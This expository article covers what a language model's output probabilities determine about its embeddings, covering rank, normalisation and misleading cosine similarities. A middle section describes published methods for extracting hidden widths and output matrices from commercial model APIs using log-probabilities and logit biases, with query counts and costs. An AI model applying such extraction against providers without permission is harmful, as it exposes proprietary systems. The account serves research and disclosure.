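The rank always equals k when the table includes enough texts and tokens for their vectors to span F and G. Let E be the matrix whose columns are the embeddings, and U the matrix whose columns are the shifted unembeddings. The table is EᵀU, which has the same rank as its transpose, UᵀE. The columns of E span F, so by a standard result that Marconato and colleagues use to compute the dimension of M, the rank of UᵀE is the dimension of F minus the dimension of the part of F that Uᵀ sends to zero. Uᵀ sends a vector to zero exactly when the vector is orthogonal to G. The rank is therefore the dimension of F minus the dimension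 of the part of F orthogonal to G, which is k.

The table contains only probabilities, so every model with these predictions has the same effective complexity. This effective complexity is also the smallest width that can produce the predictions, because we can always write a table of rank k as the product of a matrix with k columns and one with k rows, which give us k-dimensional embeddings and shifted unembeddings.

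*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that a model cannot match a distribution in every context if its width is too small for the rank of the table of logits. Adding a constant to each row of logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the rank by up to 1. For a model of width d, *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives a limit of d + 1 on the rank of the table of log-probabilities, because subtracting log Z(x) from each row can add one dimension. Log-ratios to a pivot token remove the constant, so their table has rank at most d.

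*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* also hypothesised that natural language needs a high rank, in which case a fixed width would keep models from matching real text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested this on next-token distributions measured in training data. It fitted the best possible logits of rank 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, with no other restriction. These logits matched the data far more closely than even the largest models did at the end of training. This suggests that other limitations account for most of these models' error, although a close fit on a sample of contexts does not prove that the exact rank of natural language is so low.

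### Models with different vocabularies

The theorem assumes that both models have the same vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that if the vocabularies differ, extended linear equivalence could still hold for the tokens they share, under suitable conditions on the probabilities.

Some condition of this kind is necessary because two models can assign the same probabilities to text but different probabilities to the tokens they share. Suppose the next word is "walk" with probability 0.1, "walking" with probability 0.3 and "run" with probability 0.2. A model with a token for "walking" gives the token "walk" a probability of 0.1, half that of "run". A model that splits "walking" into "walk" and "ing" gives "walk" a probability of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, twice that of "run". The log-ratio of "walk" to "run" is −0.69 in the first model and 0.69 in the second.

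If the log-ratios between shared tokens agreed after every text, the proof would work for those tokens, because it relies only on log-ratios. G would then be the span of the shared tokens' shifted unembeddings. The result would not cover directions in which only the other tokens differ.

### Are real models diverse?

Later theory, including the 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues, still assumes diversity, so it matters whether trained models have it. A large vocabulary does not guarantee diversity, because even many embeddings may not span the space.

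For the embeddings, the answer depends partly on the layer norm. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, so that they add up to zero. In three dimensions, all the resulting vectors, such as (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), lie in one plane. LayerNorm usually then adds a learned bias. With a bias of (0, 0, 1), these vectors become (1, −1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), whose coordinates add up to 1. Such vectors can span the whole space, but the coordinates of the difference between any two still add up to zero, so the differences stay in the original plane.

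LayerNorm models therefore always fail the stricter diversity condition of Nielsen and colleagues (2025), which applies to differences between embeddings, but they can satisfy the condition on the embeddings themselves. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the missing dimension in GPT-2 and Pythia. It did not find one in LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm, a version of LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean.

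Carlini and colleagues also estimated the rank of several models' logits from their responses to many prompts. This rank is within 1 of the effective complexity:

| Model | Width | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

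Five of the six models use all or nearly all of their dimensions. GPT-2 Small seemed to leave 11 of its 768 dimensions unused, but when Carlini and colleagues ran it with more precise arithmetic, they found that it uses them all, about a dozen very weakly. So it passes the exact test, although at ordinary precision it behaves like a model of width 757.

These estimates rely on singular values, which measure how far a matrix's vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero, but rounding errors in a trained network make it hard to tell zero from very small values. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2's unembeddings drop to nearly zero around the 755th of 768. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, also looked for a sharp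 drop but counted 40 weak directions in GPT-2, which leaves 728. They counted 96 of 4,096 in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 48 of 2,048 in both Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5. The share is 2.34% in all four of these models, which looks more like a common cut-off than a natural boundary in each model.

*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) measured how many dimensions make a noticeable difference to a model's predictions. It froze several language models and trained new output layers of limited rank on top of them, using about 150 million tokens. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. Effective complexity can be much higher than 1,000, because it counts every dimension that has any effect at all.

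Models can still use the weakest directions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* found neurons in GPT-2 that write almost entirely into them. These neurons barely change the logits directly, but they make the vector longer before the final layer norm. The layer norm then scales the whole vector down, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that the weak directions account for a substantial part of the length of a model's internal vectors. The theorem allows arbitrary changes in an unused direction of f, the vector after the layer norm, but changing the same direction before the layer norm can alter the predictions.

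Marconato and colleagues argue that the unused parts of trained models' representations are probably small. Many plots of embeddings and unembeddings along their directions of greatest variance show regular patterns. Large, arbitrary distortions in unused directions would dominate these plots and hide the patterns. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding about length, because a component that is large but almost the same for every text adds length but little variance.

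A direction with a small singular value can also be important. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. For each of 1,024 texts, Xu replaced the final vector's component in these directions with its average over other texts, and compared the effect with that of equally long changes in random directions. The replacements moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The effect varied widely between texts, and the total change in the probabilities was larger than for random directions in only 47 to 68% of them, depending on the model.

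Xu explains this with the text "She poured the milk into the", after which "cup" and "glass" might be equally likely. Raising the logit of "cup" by a small ε and lowering that of "glass" by the same amount changes the prediction by about ε²/2 in KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely tokens has almost no effect. The singular values weight all tokens equally, so a direction that mainly separates a few likely candidates can have a small singular value. Deleting the weakest 5, 10 or 20% of directions from the unembeddings worsened every model's predictions more than deleting the same number of random directions.

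## Recovering the representations from output probabilities alone

The proofs so far compare two models, but the same algebra works on a single model whose weights are secret. From the output probabilities, we can compute embeddings and unembeddings that match the model's vectors up to the unknown matrix A. Researchers have done this with commercial language models. In many models, the normalisation layer just before the output narrows A down to a rotation or reflection.

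### Factoring the table of log-probabilities

The method has four steps:

1. Collect the log-probability of every token after each of many texts, and put them in a table with one row per text.
2. Subtract each row's average from its entries. Like subtracting the pivot's log-probability, this cancels log Z(x). The entry becomes f(x)·(g(y) − ḡ), where ḡ is the average unembedding.
3. Compute the table's singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a product USVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are those of V. S is a diagonal matrix that holds the singular values. The number of nonzero singular values is the effective complexity k.
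4. Keep the k columns of US and V that belong to nonzero singular values. The rows of US are the recovered embeddings, and the rows of V are the recovered unembeddings.

The dot products of the recovered vectors reproduce the table, so these vectors form a model of width k that makes the same predictions as the original. If the original model is diverse, an invertible matrix A maps the recovered embeddings to the original ones.

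We can try this on the four-token example with the texts x₁ to x₄, whose embeddings are (1, 2), (2, −1), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). After x₁, the log-probabilities are −3.44, −2.44, −1.44 and −0.44, with an average of −1.94. Subtracting the averages gives this table:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
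| x₄ | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

The singular values are 3.87, 3.87, 0 and 0, so the effective complexity is 2. Because the two nonzero values are equal, the SVD has several valid forms, one of which gives these vectors:

| Text | Recovered embedding | Token | Recovered unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (2.24, 0) | man | (−0.67, −0.22) |
| x₂ | (0, 2.24) | woman | (−0.22, 0.67) |
| x₃ | (2.24, 2.24) | king | (0.22, −0.67) |
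| x₄ | (2.24, −2.24) | queen | (0.67, 0.22) |

The matrix with rows (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, −0.45) turns these embeddings into the original ones. The matrix with rows (1.34, 0.45) and (0.89, −0.45) turns them into the embeddings of the earlier transformed model, (3, 2) for x₁ and (1, −1) for x₂. We cannot tell from the probabilities which of the two models produced them.

The low rank also lets us fill in missing entries. In the example, the log-ratio of "queen" to "man" is always the sum of the log-ratios of "woman" and "king" to "man", so for a new text we only need to measure those two. Once enough complete rows are available, a new row takes far fewer requests. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimates about 800 instead of 20,000 for a model of width 4,096 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, if each request returns five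 probabilities.

The number of texts must exceed the width, or the rank will equal the number of texts. With Pythia-1.4B, Carlini and colleagues needed slightly more than 2,048 texts before the count of sizeable singular values stopped growing. They located the end of the sizeable values by finding the largest ratio between one singular value and the next.

### Results on commercial models

In early 2024, some companies' APIs, the interfaces through which programs send text to a model, returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. By combining these two features, a user could reconstruct whole rows of the table.

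With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used these methods to measure the widths of five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five were correct. The widths were 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002; the paper omits those of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. For ada and babbage, the team also recovered the whole output matrix W, whose rows are the unembeddings, for less than $20 in total. After they fitted the best d × d matrix to align the recovered W with the real one, the typical error per entry was below 0.0007, compared with a difference of about 0.02 between a randomly initialised matrix and a trained one. The fitting alone could not produce such a close match, because W has tens of thousands of rows and the fitted matrix has only d.

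Factoring recovers the output layer and the embeddings of the texts in the table, but not the network that computes f. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to deeper layers, because those layers are nonlinear.

Finlayson and colleagues developed a very similar method at the same time and applied it to gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of nearly 6,000 outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still guessed that the model's width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured rank. They were right about faulty outputs, but the argument from powers of two is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. The measurement alone shows only that the width is at most about 4,650.

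The space spanned by W's columns can be determined even though W is ambiguous, because multiplying W by an invertible matrix leaves that space unchanged. After centring, every output of the model lies in this space, which almost never coincides with another model's. Finlayson and colleagues therefore proposed using it as a signature. They found that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M fitted that checkpoint's space, but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. Users could detect some unannounced changes this way. If a model's outputs change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the layers below W.

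After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI stopped user adjustments to the logits from affecting the reported log-probabilities, and Google also changed its API. Even if an API hides the probabilities, users who can still adjust logits can search for the adjustment at which a token becomes the most likely one, which reveals its logit. The best version of this search took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Carlini and colleagues also suggested disguising the width by adding small random coordinates to the final vector and matching columns to W, and they used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide. The rank includes every dimension that affects the output, so it can't be used to tell the useful dimensions from the added ones.

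*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. But Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that the order of the tokens by probability is enough for an approximate recovery. They replaced each log-probability with the token's rank and factored the resulting table. The singular values still dropped sharply after the d-th, and for Pythia-70M the result approximated the column space of W.

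Their proof assumes that the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution and that every token's logit varies by the same amount across texts. In their data, the logits nearly met this assumption, but the embeddings were only roughly Gaussian. The order of the tokens also contains less information than their probabilities. For example, doubling a text's embedding changes the probabilities but not the order. The recovered matrix was too coarse to imitate the original, because almost none of the complete token orders that one matrix could produce were possible with the other.

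### Tables of whole continuations

The tables so far cover only the next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) studies a larger table that also covers later tokens. Each row is a text h, called a history. Each column pairs a continuation c, called a future, with a token z. The entry is the centred logit of z after h followed by c.

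For a single future, the columns form a block of rank at most d, as before. But the blocks for n futures together could have rank as high as nd, because the formula for p(y|x) doesn't relate the embedding of h to the embedding of h followed by c. In the four-token example, f(x₃) = f(x₁) + f(x₂), but this relation may not hold after we append the same word to all three texts. If the larger table does have low rank, the output layer alone therefore can't explain it, and it would be a further fact about language models.

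Golowich and colleagues built such tables with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, and kept about 50 likely tokens per future. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7B. When α is above 0.5, the sum of the squared singular values stays finite as the table grows, so for any given relative accuracy, some fixed rank is enough to approximate a table of any size. An untrained OLMo-1B had an α of only 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

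The margin above 0.5 is small, however. If the same power law held for an unlimited table, halving the remaining squared error at α = 0.536 would take a rank about 15,000 times as high. "Low rank" here means that the necessary rank stops growing as the table grows, though it can still be large.

The approximation is still good enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues wrote a target text's row as a weighted sum of other texts' rows, then generated a continuation of the target by applying the same weights to the model's logits after the other texts. The KL divergence from the model's real predictions totaled 2.85 over 15 tokens. It was 10.79 when they fitted the weights only to the next token, which confirms that relations between next-token predictions do not carry over well to longer continuations. It was 17.77 when the model itself was given only the last five tokens of the target.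 The weighted sums also held for futures made of shuffled, meaningless tokens and, to some extent, for other models.

Golowich and colleagues prove that if the rank were exactly d for every division of a text into history and future, the model would be equivalent to a simple network that stores the text so far as a vector of d numbers. For each new token, the network multiplies this vector by a matrix that depends only on the token and its position. A linear layer with a softmax then produces the predictions. Real language models only approximate this behaviour.

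### How the final normalisation layer restricts A

Factoring the next-token table leaves A free to be any invertible matrix. But most language models normalise the final vector before the output layer, which restricts A. The simplest case is RMSNorm. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives it a length of √d, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called the gain. We can apply the gain to the unembeddings instead without changing any logit. Every embedding f(x) then lies on a sphere of radius √d.

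Suppose two models of this kind have the same width and equal predictions, and at least one is diverse. Then f(x) = Af′(x), and both f(x) and f′(x) have squared length d. Therefore

f′(x)ᵀAᵀAf′(x) = f′(x)ᵀf′(x), or f′(x)ᵀSf′(x) = 0 with S = AᵀA − I.

S is symmetric, so it has d(d+1)/2 unknown entries, and each text gives one linear equation for them. If d(d+1)/2 texts give independent equations, the only solution is S = 0. Then AᵀA = I, so A is a rotation or reflection.

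In two dimensions, three suitable texts are enough. If f′ sends them to (√2, 0), (0, √2) and (1, 1), the first two equations make the diagonal entries of S zero, and the third then makes the off-diagonal entry zero too. With only the first two texts, A could still turn the circle into a tilted ellipse through the same two points.

For d = 4,096, the argument requires 8,390,656 independent texts. There are far more possible texts than that, so the condition fails only if all the embeddings satisfy some other quadratic equation of the same form. The normalisation cuts the number of free values in A from 16.8 million to 8.4 million, which is the number needed to specify a rotation.

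The restriction also rules out some predictions. In the four-token example, f(x₃) is the sum of f(x₁) and f(x₂), and f(x₄) is their difference, so f(x₃) and f(x₄) are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides f(x₁) and f(x₂). In any parallelogram, the squared lengths of the diagonals add up to twice the sum of the squared lengths of two adjacent sides. If all four vectors had the same length r, this would give 2r² = 4r², which is impossible for r > 0. So no two-dimensional model with RMSNorm and no biases can make these predictions.

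Carlini and colleagues reached the same conclusion about A from the outputs of a single model. The recovered embeddings lie on an ellipsoid, which is a sphere stretched by an unknown linear map. Finding the ellipsoid's equation gives AᵀA, which determines A up to a rotation or reflection. Their method uses d(d+1)/2 + d + 1 texts, because it also has to find the ellipsoid's centre and uses one output as the origin. They tested it successfully on Pythia-14M.

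They also proved that, for a transformer with RMSNorm, no analysis of the outputs can determine the rotation of the vectors. One can rotate the vectors throughout the model and adjust each layer's weights to compensate, because rotating a vector before normalising it has the same effect as rotating it afterwards. The rotated transformer has the same architecture and makes exactly the same predictions.

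### Biases, LayerNorm and other exceptions

If the model has an output bias, equal predictions allow a shift as well as a linear map: h(x) = Ah′(x) + s, where h(x) is the normalised vector. Requiring h and h′ to have the same length now gives

h′(x)ᵀSh′(x) + 2(Aᵀs)·h′(x) + |s|² = 0.

Since |h′(x)|² = d, we can write the constant |s|² as a multiple of h′(x)ᵀh′(x) and combine it with the first term, which leaves d(d+3)/2 unknowns. With that many independent texts, Aᵀs must be zero, so the normalisation also removes the shift (s = 0), and A is again a rotation or reflection. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) get the same number of texts by counting the terms in the equation of an ellipsoid with an unknown centre.

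Because LayerNorm removes one dimension, its normalised vectors lie on a sphere in d − 1 dimensions. If LayerNorm then adds a learned bias, we can multiply the bias by W and treat the result as an output bias. The cases compare as follows:

| Final layers | What the predictions leave open | Independent texts needed | For d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation, no bias | Any invertible matrix | d | 4,096 |
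| No normalisation, output bias | Any invertible matrix and a shift | d + 1 | 4,097 |
| RMSNorm, no bias | Rotation or reflection in d dimensions | d(d+1)/2 | 8,390,656 |
| RMSNorm, output bias | Rotation or reflection in d dimensions | d(d+3)/2 | 8,394,752 |
| LayerNorm, no bias | Rotation or reflection in d − 1 dimensions | d(d−1)/2 | 8,386,560 |
| LayerNorm, with bias | Rotation or reflection in d − 1 dimensions | (d−1)(d+2)/2 | 8,390,655 |

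For LayerNorm, the table describes only the part of each vector that varies between texts. The components of the unembeddings along the direction that LayerNorm removes affect the predictions only through the bias.

The result applies to embeddings without the gain. Many people who study a model's final vectors use them after the gain, and the matrix that relates two models' vectors is then generally not a rotation. It is ΓRΓ′⁻¹, where R is the rotation and Γ and Γ′ are diagonal matrices of the two models' gains. Dividing out each model's gain before comparing the vectors recovers the rotation.

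Real normalisation layers also add a small constant, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This makes every vector slightly shorter than √d, by an amount that depends on the text, so A only has to be close to a rotation. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) measured these lengths in a model of width 64 and in a Llama 3 model of width 4,096. The lengths clustered near √d in both models, and more tightly in the larger one. But small differences in length can still leave A loosely determined in directions where the embeddings have only small components.

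Finding the ellipsoid from outputs alone is much harder than finding the column space. The same paper recovered it accurately for the model of width 64, but estimated that the necessary outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at September 2025 prices. The computing time grows with the sixth power of d, and a rough extrapolation gave thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. Finlayson and colleagues therefore proposed the ellipsoid as a signature that is hard to forge. These practical limits do not affect the theorem, and anyone with both models' weights can compute A directly.

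Other knowledge about a model might restrict A further. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues suggested assuming that all unembeddings have the same length, which would also determine W up to a rotation. But their evidence was that the lengths in Pythia are small and roughly normally distributed, which is weaker than a constraint built into the architecture. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that companies often store weights as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. Few rotations of W would consist only of such numbers, so in principle this could identify the real matrix, although finding it is NP-hard in general. Weight decay, a training method that penalises large weights, can also favour some members of the equivalence class over others.

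## Lengths, angles and cosine similarity

Most statements about lengths and angles don't follow from a model's predictions. People often describe a model's vectors in these terms, saying that a token's nearest neighbours have related meanings or that the vectors of two texts are almost perpendicular. Such a statement follows from the predictions only if it is true of every model that makes the same predictions. We can test it by multiplying the embeddings by an arbitrary invertible matrix A and the shifted unembeddings by A⁻ᵀ, which leaves the predictions unchanged, and checking whether the statement is still true.

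### What an invertible matrix preserves

Cosine similarity, the most common measure of how close two vectors are, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The last column of the table compares the original four-token model with the transformed one, where A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

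| Property | Survives? | Reason | Original → transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, up to a constant per text | Yes | A and A⁻ᵀ cancel in the dot product | "Queen" minus "man" after x₁: 3 → 3 |
| Rank | Yes | An invertible matrix cannot flatten a space | Embeddings span 2 dimensions → 2 |
| Linear independence | Yes | A weighted sum of vectors is zero exactly when the same sum of their images is zero | f(x₁) and f(x₂): independent → independent |
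| Ratios along a line | Yes | A stretches all parts of a line equally | Midpoint of "woman" and "king" is also that of "man" and "queen" → still true |
| Length | No | A stretches some directions more than others | Length of f(x₁): 2.24 → 3.61 |
| Angle and cosine similarity | No | Uneven stretching tilts vectors towards or away from each other | Woman − man and king − man: 90° → 135° |
| Orthogonality | No | A right angle is an angle like any other | f(x₁) and f(x₂): 90° → 78.7° |
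| Nearest neighbours | No | Distances in different directions change by different factors | Nearest to "man": "woman" and "king" → "king" and "queen" |
| Principal components | No | A changes how much the vectors vary in each direction | Unembeddings' variance along the first component: 50% → 87% |
| Single coordinates | No | Each new coordinate mixes the old ones | First coordinate of f(x₁): 1 → 3 |

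Lengths and angles depend on dot products between vectors of the same kind. Applying A to the embeddings changes the dot product of two embeddings v and w to (Av)·(Aw) = vᵀAᵀAw. This equals v·w for all v and w only if AᵀA = I, meaning A is a rotation or reflection. The dot product of an embedding and a shifted unembedding does not change, because it is a log-ratio of two probabilities. For example, if f(x) is perpendicular to g(woman) − g(man), then "woman" and "man" are equally likely after x in every equivalent model. Perpendicularity between two embeddings f(x₁) and f(x₂) implies nothing about the predictions on its own.

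The transformation can reverse which of two tokens is closer to a third. In the original model, "queen" is the token farthest from "man", at a distance of 1.41, while "woman" and "king" are both at a distance of 1. In the transformed model, "queen" is at a distance of 1 and "woman" is at 1.41.

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The original unembeddings form a square and vary equally in every direction, so they have no leading component. The transformed unembeddings vary mostly along a direction close to the line from "king" to "woman". Someone who plotted them might conclude that this is the main contrast in the vocabulary. For any diverse model, we can also choose an A that makes the unembeddings vary equally in all directions.

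A finding about one coordinate, such as "coordinate 212 is large for texts about law", depends on the coordinate system in the same way. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested quadratic functions of a model's vectors under a change of coordinates. Functions that could use all products of coordinates reproduced their scores to machine precision, but functions limited to a few products did not.

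The distortions can be as large as we like. An invertible matrix can send any d linearly independent vectors to any other d linearly independent vectors. In a diverse model of width 4,096, we could pick 4,096 texts with linearly independent embeddings and make them all perpendicular to one another, or put every pair at an angle of 1°. But that choice would fix A, and with it the angles between all other texts' embeddings, so we can't set every cosine independently.

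The final normalisation layer can remove this freedom. Once we move RMSNorm's gain into the unembeddings, the layer can restrict A to a rotation or reflection. When it does, the predictions determine all lengths, angles and nearest neighbours, except for the effect of the unembeddings' arbitrary origin. They still do not determine individual coordinates.

### The origin of the unembeddings

A second problem is that cosines between unembeddings depend on the free shift c. A cosine measures the angle between two vectors at the origin, and c moves all the unembeddings relative to the origin.

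In the original four-token model, "woman" is at (1, 0) and "king" at (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If we add (10, 10) to every unembedding, they move to (11, 10) and (10, 11), and their cosine rises to 0.995. If we instead subtract the average unembedding, (0.5, 0.5), they move to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and their cosine is −1. The distance between them is 1.41 in all three cases. So the cosine between raw unembeddings depends on two arbitrary choices, A and c, while the distance depends only on A.

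Trained models do have such a shift. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) write that researchers in 2019 thought token vectors occupied a narrow cone, which would make the cosine between any two of them high. A 2021 study then found that the vectors spread out almost evenly around their centre, and that the cone came mainly from the distance between this centre and the origin.

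*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces the shift to the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. After text x, ordinary gradient descent adds a multiple of (1 − p)f(x) to the correct token's unembedding and the same multiple of −pf(x) to every other token's, where p is the probability the model gave the token being updated. The probabilities sum to 1, so these changes sum to zero and the average unembedding stays the same. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each change according to the size of earlier ones. This rescaling differs between tokens, so the changes need not sum to zero and the average unembedding can drift.

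The drift does not affect the probabilities in exact arithmetic, but it can produce large logits, which increase rounding errors. Stollenwerk and colleagues subtracted the average unembedding after every training step in models of 16 to 221 million parameters. This made training less sensitive to high learning rates.

### Word2vec and other classical word vectors

The same ambiguity affects the word vectors that researchers used before large language models. Word2vec, in its best-known version, learns a word vector w for each word and a context vector c for the same word when it appears near another. The training data mixes real pairs of neighbouring words with k random pairs for each real one. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + exp(−w·c)).

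Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products training aims for. Suppose a pair occurs n times in the text, and would occur m times if words were paired at random. The training data then contains n real copies of the pair and about km random ones, so the best estimate of the probability is n/(n + km). This gives exp(w·c) = n/(km), or

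w·c = log(n/m) − log k.

The term log(n/m) is the pair's pointwise mutual information. If a pair occurs 40 times where chance would give 2, and k = 5, the dot product should be log 20 − log 5 = 1.39. Training therefore factors a table of these values into word vectors and context vectors, much as the SVD factors a language model's table of log-probabilities. If the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce the table exactly, training fits frequent pairs more accurately than rare ones.

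Word2vec's formula depends only on the dot products, so we can choose A as freely as in a language model. But it depends on each dot product, not just on the differences between them, so there is no free shift. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* (Mu, Yang and Zheng, 2018) gives an example with three words at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). An equally good solution puts them at (0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375). The angle between the first two falls from 90° to 7°, and other equally good solutions bring it as close to zero as we like.

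For vectors with K coordinates, *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) counts K × K free values and removes them by fixing K of the context vectors in advance. This makes the numbers from different runs comparable, but every cosine still depends on the choice of fixed vectors, which is a convention.

Levy and Goldberg ran into the problem when they factored a similar table by SVD. They could multiply the word vectors by the singular values, or multiply both sets of vectors by the square roots of the singular values. Both choices give the same dot products between the two sets, but the second did much better on tests of word meaning. They wrote that the theoretical reason was unclear.

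Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, recognised that such choices replace one solution with another equally good one. The cosines all stay the same only if we rotate or reflect all the vectors together or scale them by a common factor. For vectors with d coordinates, this leaves d(d+1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines, or 45,149 for d = 300.

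To measure the effect, they used WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, two lists of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between the human ratings and the cosines, where 1 means perfect agreement. They tested 300-dimensional vectors from word2vec and GloVe, another method based on co-occurrence counts. For each, they compared three equally good solutions: the vectors as trained, a standardised version with uncorrelated coordinates of equal overall size, and a version with each coordinate rescaled to raise the score.

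| Vectors | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, as trained | 0.601 | 0.371 |
| GloVe, standardised | 0.641 | 0.402 |
| GloVe, rescaled for the test | 0.679 | 0.560 |
| word2vec, as trained | 0.700 | 0.441 |
| word2vec, standardised | 0.645 | 0.475 |
| word2vec, rescaled for the test | 0.797 | 0.583 |

The rescaled versions have an unfair advantage, because Carrington and colleagues chose 300 scale factors using the same pairs on which they then computed the score. They acknowledge that a fair test would use separate pairs. The standardised versions do not have this problem. On WordSim-353, word2vec leads GloVe by 0.099 as trained but by only 0.004 after standardisation. That lead therefore depends heavily on which solution training happened to produce, unlike the lead on SimLex-999, which stays at about 0.07.

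Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) had already warned about such comparisons in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*. They found that design choices and tuning explained much of the advantage of neural word vectors over older count-based methods.

### Cosine similarity in recommender systems

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied a recommender system simple enough to solve exactly. Its table X records which users chose which items. The system approximates X by XPQᵀ, where the rows of Q are the item vectors and the rows of XP are the user vectors. The dot product of a user vector and an item vector predicts whether the user will choose the item, but people often use the cosine between two item vectors to measure how similar the items are.

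Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty that discourages large values. Steck and colleagues compared two common versions, in which |·|² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty:

1. |X − XPQᵀ|² + λ|PQᵀ|²
2. |X − XPQᵀ|² + λ(|XP|² + |Q|²)

The first objective depends on P and Q only through their product. We can multiply each column of P by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of Q by the same number without changing the objective or the predictions, but the cosines change.

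Suppose that mostly the same users choose two items, and the best PQᵀ has the rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). These three sets of item vectors all belong to optimal solutions:

| Item 1 | Item 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
| (0.67, 0.22) | (0.67, −0.22) | 0.80 |
| (0.64, 0.07) | (0.64, −0.07) | 0.98 |

Steck and colleagues prove that if the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, there is always an optimal solution that matches the extreme case in the first row. Every pair of different items is perpendicular, so each item is similar only to itself. This doesn't make the recommendations worse. The item vectors in this solution all have length 1, so ranking the items by their cosine with a user gives the same order as ranking them by predicted score.

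The second objective penalises the two sets of vectors separately, which removes the free rescaling. For two positive numbers whose product is 6, the sum of squares is 37 for 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and smallest, at 12, when both are about 2.45. The penalty balances the two sets of vectors in a similar way, so only rotations and reflections remain free. Mu and colleagues had proved the same for word2vec with a penalty on both tables, and their version did consistently better than ordinary word2vec in a preliminary test on word analogies.

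Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and trained 50-dimensional vectors. Under the first objective, three reasonable rescalings gave very different similarities between items, though the researchers compared them only by eye. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but their proofs cover only linear models. For a language model, the freedom to choose A follows directly from the softmax formula.

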